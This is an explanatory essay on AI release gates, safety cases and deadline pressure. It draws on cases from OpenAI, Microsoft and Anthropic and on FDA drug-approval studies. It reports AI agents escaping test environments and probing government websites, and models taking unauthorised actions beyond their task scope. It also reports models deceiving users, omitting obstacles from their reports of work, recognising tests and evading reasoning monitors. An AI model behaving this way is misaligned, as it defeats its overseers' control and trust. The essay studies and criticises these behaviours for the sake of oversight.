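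The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look for evidence that supports going ahead. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers and left many hazards unresolved, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. That safety case would have passed a gate that requires only a finished document. To be useful at a gate, a safety case needs reviewers who try to disprove it and a rule for handling the hazards it leaves open.

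### What outsiders can check

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for a major release. For a model above the High level, it also publishes information about safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers internal deployment, the tests for each capability level, safeguards and possible routes to harm, and includes a log of changes. Readers can use the card to check whether OpenAI ran the kinds of test it had promised.

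Outside readers have a much harder time checking whether the gate was binding. The disclosures OpenAI promises do not include the advisory group's recommendation, so readers may not learn if the chief executive rejects it. OpenAI can also summarise or redact results to protect safety or its intellectual property. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. If staff disagree about whether to make a safety incident public, the advisory group decides.

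Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI arranges outside testing if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, so such testing is not an automatic condition of release. OpenAI went further in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring under protocols that cover on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company can see evidence that a system card leaves out, but they depend on OpenAI for access, so the terms for disputes and publication will affect how much the public learns.

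Regulators and courts can impose requirements as well as inspect documents. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It also considers updating the report for its most capable models every six months. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, which the chief executive could not waive.

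### Waivers for high-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies have a written waiver procedure for their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, set it out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum has special rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that recommends whether to end someone's disability payments would probably qualify.

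Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for such a system:

- test it before deployment
- assess its likely impact in writing
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- give humans suitable oversight and the ability to intervene
- offer the people affected a remedy or an appeal
- consult users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI for that purpose until the use complies. The default is therefore to stop, even for systems already in operation, where stopping can interrupt a service people need.

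An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks in its setting and determine in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The first reason might apply if a veterans' hospital would otherwise have to switch off a reliable sepsis warning system because it had not finished consulting the public. The second is much broader, since managers facing a deadline could describe many delays as unacceptable.

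The officer has to keep a central record of waivers, reconsider them when circumstances change significantly, and report each one to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary of its waivers with the reasons for them. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI's chief executive to announce that a release went ahead against the advisory group's advice. OMB does not have to approve a federal waiver, though, and learns of it after the officer has granted it. The officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, and so has a reason to want the system running.

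Waiving a required practice, such as testing, can be riskier than allowing a release despite a known fault. If the retailer's chief executive allowed a trial despite the gap in the order records, the company would know what could go wrong and could limit the trial to 200 customers. An agency that waived testing would not have the evidence to choose such a limit. It could monitor the system more closely to compensate, but monitoring finds a fault only after the system has begun to affect people.

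M-25-21 also exempts pilot projects from the minimum practices, but only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. This lets an agency learn from a small trial before doing all the work that full use would require. However, an agency could keep a system outside the gate by extending its pilot, so a pilot's end date needs as much protection as a waiver's expiry date.

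## Have release gates changed what companies released?

Five decisions by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2026 give some evidence of what gates do in practice. In three of them, the company held work back or added safeguards. A rule written beforehand clearly settled only one, Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.

| Decision | Written rule in force | What the company did | What settled it |
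|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A joint board with OpenAI reviews models before deployment | Reportedly ran the test without the board's approval | Microsoft's judgement, against the rule |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some safety tests can block a launch, but none covers flattery | Launched the update, then withdrew it | Judgement |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards unless tests show the model is well below a threshold | Released the model with the stricter safeguards | The rule |
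| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September to October 2026 | Safeguards during development for models at the Critical level | Paused some training, then resumed | Partly the rule, mostly judgement |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception can block a launch, with no published limit | Withheld the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Judgement |

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

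Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint release gate before most AI developers had published a safety policy. Microsoft calls it the Deployment Safety Board and says its procedures date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include use in a Microsoft product.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine on users in India, who did not know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Microsoft has written that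 the board did review GPT-4 but has not given a date, so both accounts could be true if the review came after the test.

Microsoft's early test of its Bing chatbot produced warnings that the company could have used. Users in India apparently used the chatbot months before its public launch in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Semafor reported that early testers had complained of problems, and that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test or anything it might have learned there. OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to move slowly because reducing inaccurate and strange responses might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft launched anyway. The chatbot then called itself Sydney and declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and Microsoft limited its responses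 soon after the launch.

If The New Yorker's account is right, the gate failed because Microsoft already had the model and the users, so it could run the test without the board's involvement. A technical control, such as software that sends public traffic only to models with an approval on file, would have been harder to bypass. The rule would also have to define a release by who uses the model, because people in India used the same chatbot whether Microsoft called it a test or a launch.

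### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI followed its own procedure when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. But the procedure had no launch test for the update's main fault, sycophancy (a model's tendency to please users even when that is bad for them), although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's review of the episode, explains that the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results more to track progress.

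The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

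Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against these doubts and launched. In its review, OpenAI describes this as the company's decision and names no individual.

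The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the new training signal. If 1,000 people try the update, flattery might earn 40 extra thumbs-up while the update encourages five people in distress to do something rash. Those five may well press thumbs-up too, so the test would show an improvement and miss the harm. Testing 100,000 people would only make the misleading result look more certain.

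Vague doubts can be worth acting on even when they are often wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel that something is off in 80% of faulty updates, but also in 30% of sound ones. When they do feel it, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

Most of the updates that testers doubt would still be fine. But delaying a personality change by a week does little harm, so the break-even probability (*C* / *L*) could easily be below 23%. OpenAI could have used that week to ask the testers what bothered them and write a test for it.

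OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI made both the launch and withdrawal decisions by judgement. It could withdraw the model quickly because the model ran on its own servers.

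OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an additional "alpha" phase. The new rule makes testers' doubts a formal part of the decision, but someone must still decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch. A stricter rule might hold a launch whenever two expert testers object, until someone has tested the behaviour they describe.

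### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic also had an ambiguous result a month later, but its policy already covered that case. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, a model needed stricter safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer.

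Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and a good written plan is far from a working weapon. The trial could not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it made it hard to argue that the model was safely below the threshold.

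Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stricter safeguards, before it knew whether the model needed them. These included filters for dangerous requests about the four kinds of weapon and tighter security for the model's weights, such as a rule that no single employee could authorise access to them. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the stricter safeguards because it could rule out that this model had reached the threshold.

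Here the written rule decided the outcome. If the policy had required safeguards only after proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without them on the same evidence. The rule added safeguards to the release without visibly delaying it, since Anthropic had them ready. The company might have used them even without a rule, though in a later review it credited the policy with getting them built.

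On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the rule's stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The old standard may have been impossible for any company to meet. But the change eased the requirements for a model that was about to launch, and outsiders have most reason to be suspicious of a change made at that point.

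### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI followed a similar precautionary rule on 7 August 2026, when it began to treat Astra as a Critical model, which needs safeguards even during development. It already had another reason for caution, because research models had got beyond their permitted environment in July. Astra was not involved in that incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the rule for Critical models cannot explain the whole response.

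On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs could not resume until staff moved them to more secure systems. Staff moved safety and alignment research first. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great.

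OpenAI did pause, but it continued smaller training runs to study how models behaved, and Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* presents the slowdown as the written framework taking effect, and compares it with OpenAI's tighter controls on biology in June. That description fits the stricter controls on Astra, but the framework did not set the pause at two weeks or state what evidence should end it, and OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

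OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after the announcement. The company had strengthened the model's protections against harmful cyber actions, so customers received something different from what OpenAI would otherwise have shipped. It is unclear how much the two-week pause in training delayed the launch, because OpenAI was training other models at the same time and could do some of the remaining work on Astra in parallel.

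The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model again got outside its permitted environment. By OpenAI's later account, it covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

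The word "confident" leaves the decision to the judgement of the people making it. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training three days before training resumed, but it was still working on a framework to make them definite. The decision to resume therefore depended on judgement, which may have been sound.

A more precise rule was already in force for individual training runs, and staff may have broken it. In August, OpenAI had introduced monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the run immediately, as Fortune (2026) also reported. If this rule applied to the alert on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the job well over an hour too late, because it took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added an automatic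 pause, so people under pressure can no longer keep investigating instead of pausing the run.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by 11 September demand for Astra had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a large training run can free computers for paying customers. This doesn't show that OpenAI paused for that reason, and the incidents of July and September gave it ample cause, but the pause may have cost the company less than one at another time would have.

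### GPT-6.1 Astra

The pauses interrupted training. OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company delayed GPT-6.1 because it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment and on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization" (Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). On the latter, the model would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and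 that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Persistence helps an agent book a hotel when a payment page fails and it has to try again, but it is dangerous if the agent responds to a refused card by looking for another card in the user's email. Someone therefore has to decide how much unauthorised behaviour is too much. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit on this, and none of its three tracked areas has a limit on deception.

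The closest written rule, which OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, made deception a possible reason to block a launch. OpenAI has not publicly linked the two decisions, but both concerned how a model behaved towards ordinary users, and this time the company decided before users had the model. Jain said the model had not met a "bar". OpenAI has not published a score, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set that bar before seeing the results. The company's procedure gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designated person, and Jain made the public statements.

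The comparison with GPT-6 Astra was demanding on one new test, which measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Any lapse by a successor would therefore count as a regression.

A rule that a new model must be at least as well aligned as the previous one can let an unsafe model through if the previous one was also unsafe. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (discussed in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to be aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret,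 but the institute's Robert Kirk was still concerned because it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI planned to keep working with the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and correct its faults in later versions. On 26 October, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of the same generation. Its tests include whether the model heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Rojas reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

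The evidence on its safety was mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the system card that OpenAI published with the model. Set beside GPT-6 Astra, the new model:

- performed similarly on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work
- was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work
- showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested
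- was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning

OpenAI also saw that the model had become easier to trick into giving forbidden answers, and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed in some ways, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had regressed in others. This may be reasonable, since omitting an obstacle from a report is usually less harmful than taking an unauthorised action, and GPT-6.1 Astra's regressions may have been much larger. But honest reporting matters a great deal with agents, because a user who reads that a task is complete has little reason to check. OpenAI has not published the two models' scores side by side, so readers cannot tell where the company set the threshold for release.

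Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned and expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. A model that recognises tests more often may behave better during them than in real use. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, though they don't show that its real behaviour is worse.

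Despite these doubts, withholding the release changed what customers used. They never got a model that OpenAI's staff had found more deceptive and less careful about permission, and they used the older one for seven weeks.

### How outside experts judged the Astra decision

Experts outside the company mostly supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the model but thought it should not have decided alone. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments the next day. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but he wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the cause in place. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI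 would therefore need to show that the improvement holds in situations its engineers did not use to correct the fault.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports a hard gate, but alignment has no agreed standard like the one for brakes. Baronchelli added that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. He was also concerned that testing one agent alone does not always show how a group of agents will behave. A gate that tests a single copy of a model could miss faults that appear only in groups.

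Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. He thought companies' talk of slowing down had brought little change. Jackson, writing for the AI publication Transformer, argued that OpenAI deserved credit but had strong financial reasons to launch, and that the public should not have to depend on its good intentions. He pointed to incidents that OpenAI had been slow to report to the people affected.

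These commentators were reacting within a day to a short public explanation, and none of them had the test results. Their agreement that OpenAI was right therefore shows that the stated reasons were good, but not that they were complete.

Some observers suspected a publicity motive. Reece, a software developer, presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Wall Street Journal article to lower expectations before its developer conference the next day. Jackson expected others to claim that OpenAI was making its products seem powerful to attract investors, but he doubted it. Investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI may have timed the news carefully and still had a sincere reason to withhold the model.

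### The decisions outsiders don't see

Five published decisions cannot show how often gates work, because companies choose most of what becomes public. Suppose a developer makes 20 release decisions in a year. It approves 14 models that meet every condition. Its safety staff object to the other six, and it approves three of those anyway and delays three. If it announces two of the delays and none of the disputed approvals, outsiders will think it stops when its staff object, even though it went ahead in half of those cases.

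Both of the doubtful approvals among the five became public in unusual ways. Journalists reported Microsoft's test in India. The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT so noticeably that users could see the fault, and OpenAI then explained that its testers had had doubts beforehand. If the update's effects had been subtler, the testers' doubts would probably have remained internal.

Delays can be just as hard to see. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and its September pause five days after it began. A company that postpones a model before announcing a launch date doesn't have to tell anyone. The published cases may therefore understate how often gates delay models, and they leave out any fault that engineers fixed early because they expected a gate to block the release. But a company can also describe an ordinary engineering delay as caution.

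Commercial and safety reasons can also favor the same decision. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, it reduced the danger of misuse and gained influence over who could use a sought-after product. GPT-6.1 Astra would have had a cheaper and more capable successor within weeks, so OpenAI may have lost less by skipping it than it seemed to in September. There is no evidence that this decided the matter, and losing the launch still hurt OpenAI.

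A developer could make its reasons easier to check by publishing the required score before the final tests and the result afterwards, including for models it withholds. It could also publish each year how many release decisions it made, how many involved a model that had not met a condition, and how many of those models it approved anyway. These counts need not reveal anything about a model's design, and they would include approvals that no journalist or user had noticed.

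## What do launch deadlines do to safety decisions?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had planned to launch the model within weeks, so a planned launch does not always override a safety objection. But a deadline can do harm even when nobody wants to override an objection. Testers may run out of time to find a fault, or engineers to repair it. The people in charge may read an unclear result as a good one because they can't wait for a better test.

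Suppose a developer plans to launch a model six weeks after testers receive the final version. Testing takes four weeks, repairing a severe fault takes three, and checking the repaired model takes one more. Testers can finish every test before the launch, but the developer can repair and recheck a severe fault in time only if testers find it in the first two weeks, so results from the second half of testing come too late. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date stays the same, testers can finish only three-quarters of the tests, and the developer can't repair and recheck even a severe fault found on the first day.

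A fixed launch date can also force a decision before a test result is understood. Just before launch, testers might report that the model gave dangerous help in 4 of 200 trials, but that a mistake in the test could explain it. Another week of work would settle the question. If the launch can't be delayed, someone has to guess, as managers did the night before the Challenger launch when they overruled engineers who could not prove that the cold was dangerous.

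### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best measurements of these effects come from drug approval, because researchers can follow each drug for years after the decision. Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in exchange the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) gives the limits as six months for "priority" drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

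In the best-known study of these deadlines, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. They found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

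The FDA objected that Carpenter's data contained mistakes, and its economist Clark Nardinelli wrote to the journal. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five warnings, but said the agency's records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

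Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a dispute over four or five warnings matters a great deal. The correction reduced the difference between the groups from nearly fivefold to threefold. Treating the drugs as random samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 2 to 18 percentage points. The study supports a real difference but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

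Later studies disagree about whether drugs approved near a deadline have more safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and found significantly more safety problems among those approved near a deadline. But *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs from an internal FDA database and found no link between review times and later problems. Its measures included how close each drug's approval was to the FDA's target date (Mezher, *FDA Officials*, 2017).

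The studies counted different safety outcomes. Nearly half of the 123 problems in Downing's study were public safety communications, which are often milder than a withdrawal. Schick's team, which worked at the FDA and included Nardinelli, counted only withdrawals and boxed warnings. Their study had 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs that received warnings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

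Schick and colleagues suggest that reviewers could not have detected the later problems from the data they had. If so, extra weeks of review would not have helped, though larger or longer trials might have. Carpenter's 2012 paper covers a longer period than his first study and again finds that decisions pile up before deadlines and that approvals made then have more problems afterwards. It points to a different mechanism. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that deadlines may cut short the last stage of review, when staff discuss the label and plans for managing risks.

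The label helps reduce a drug's risks by telling doctors the dose and which patients should not take the drug. A reviewer might therefore be right to approve a drug but leave too little time to make it safe to use.

### Month-ends, December and holidays

All the near-deadline comparisons share a weakness. Drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to judge, so drugs approved near a deadline may be riskier even if the deadline doesn't affect the quality of the review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided much of this problem by studying dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to assess.

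The data cover US approvals from 1980 to 2016, and approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. US approvals jumped in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals in other countries did not. Approvals jumped before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

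Cohen and colleagues knew of no regulator with an official quota for these dates. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a quota should have produced a rush then instead of in December. The researchers concluded that reviewers were finishing pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The estimate was similar in the United States and the European Union, although the US figure was only marginally significant. The number of reports per drug approved in December was also higher in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month.

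Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations:

- **Regulators might save difficult drugs for the end of the year.** But December drugs were no more novel, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they targeted.
- **Companies might time risky applications to reach a busy reviewer.** For US drugs with known application dates, those due for a decision in December did not have more adverse effects. Only the drugs that the FDA actually approved in December did.

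The measure of harm is weaker than that of timing. It relies on suspected reactions that doctors, patients and companies report, and a popular drug gets more reports because more people take it. The US results held after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug, but use is hard to measure fully.

For this reason, their estimate of deaths deserves caution. They multiply 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reports per drug and by 20%, which gives roughly 18,500 extra reports. Deaths make up 7.6% of US reports, so they arrive at about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. They assume that the drug caused each reported death and that hasty review caused all the extra reports.

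### Why a rushed reviewer approves

A reviewer who runs out of time could also reject the drug. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more attractive because everyone can see them, whereas nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients protest against rejections straight away, while the harm from a bad approval usually appears much later. Among the drugs that had a safety problem in the study by Downing and colleagues, the first one came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

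Carpenter and colleagues describe the same imbalance for the agency as a whole. Missing deadlines is an obvious failure that could soon cost the FDA money, while the damage to its reputation from worse decisions is uncertain and may take years. This would push reviewers to interpret unclear results favourably, but none of the studies observed reviewers interpreting results. The studies also can't separate that pressure from a shortage of time, because no one randomly assigned drugs to deadlines and recorded what the reviewers did.

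Deadlines could do more harm at AI companies than at the FDA, because an AI company decides whether to release its own product and earns money from the launch, while FDA reviewers don't sell the drugs they judge. But a company can quickly withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a mistake that appears within days does less harm in AI than in medicine, unless someone has already used the model for an attack.

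### The launch of GPT-4o

The most detailed public account of a launch deadline at an AI company is a July 2024 Washington Post report on the launch of GPT-4o that May. Three anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry through tests for catastrophic risks. The company's leaders had already set the launch date, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

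The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from staff. The tests were OpenAI's first major chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which was meant to make such testing more rigorous. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the framework had become an afterthought.

A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said the week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had practised for several weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in different cities so they could start as soon as the model was ready. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

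Both accounts can be true. A prepared team can fit a lot of testing into a week, because much of the time in any evaluation goes on finding experts and writing questions, which can be done beforehand. Analysing the results is harder to speed up, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to do so. One week would also have left little time to fix a serious fault.

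OpenAI had a plan for that problem. In April, company leaders including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Deciding this in advance was sensible because the company could keep its launch date and its party even if the tests went badly, which reduced the pressure to explain away a bad result. But "alarming" was vague, and people would have had only a few days to decide whether a result met that condition.

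### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this reckless. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper had spoken to eight people, and that OpenAI was also devoting fewer resources to the tests and less time to reducing the risks they found.

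When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. A framework describes how a company intends to test, so it can't show how many days testers had for a particular model. Even staff may not know, since a former employee told the newsletter that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether anyone had done it.

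The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss. A developer can reuse tests from earlier models and automate more of them, and a small update needs less work than a new kind of system. However, some tests take months because they follow people working in a laboratory, and others depend on outsiders having time to think of new attacks. Developers drop these tests first if a schedule shrinks to days.

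Companies also sometimes launch models without safety documents. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, also without one.

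A company that publishes its test document after launch may have finished the tests before launch and been slow to write them up. But outsiders could not check the tests before people started using the model. If the document must exist before launch, the writer also has to record any gaps in the evidence while the company can still act on them.

### Evidence from 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn evidence about how the company had reviewed earlier models. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is one person's account of what Altman told her in an old dispute, and it does not establish whether the model skipped the board's review.

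Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, testified that the company had become more "product-focused" during her time there, according to NeuronFeed. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Her testimony is about priorities, so it helps little in establishing how many days testers had.

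Haste can also be dangerous long before a launch. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to a culture that put rapid development above safety. These are one side's allegations, but they concern a kind of deadline pressure that a rule about launch dates would not cover, because the model involved had no launch date.

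Outside evaluators may now get more time, because OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let them assess models during training instead of only before launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that OpenAI had not yet named any partners or set terms of access. OpenAI named four partners in November. Earlier access mainly helps engineers fix faults, because evaluators can report them during training. Evaluators will still need to repeat some tests on the final version, which may behave differently. More time also won't resolve the doubts that Huo (2026) reports, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are.

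### A minimum testing period

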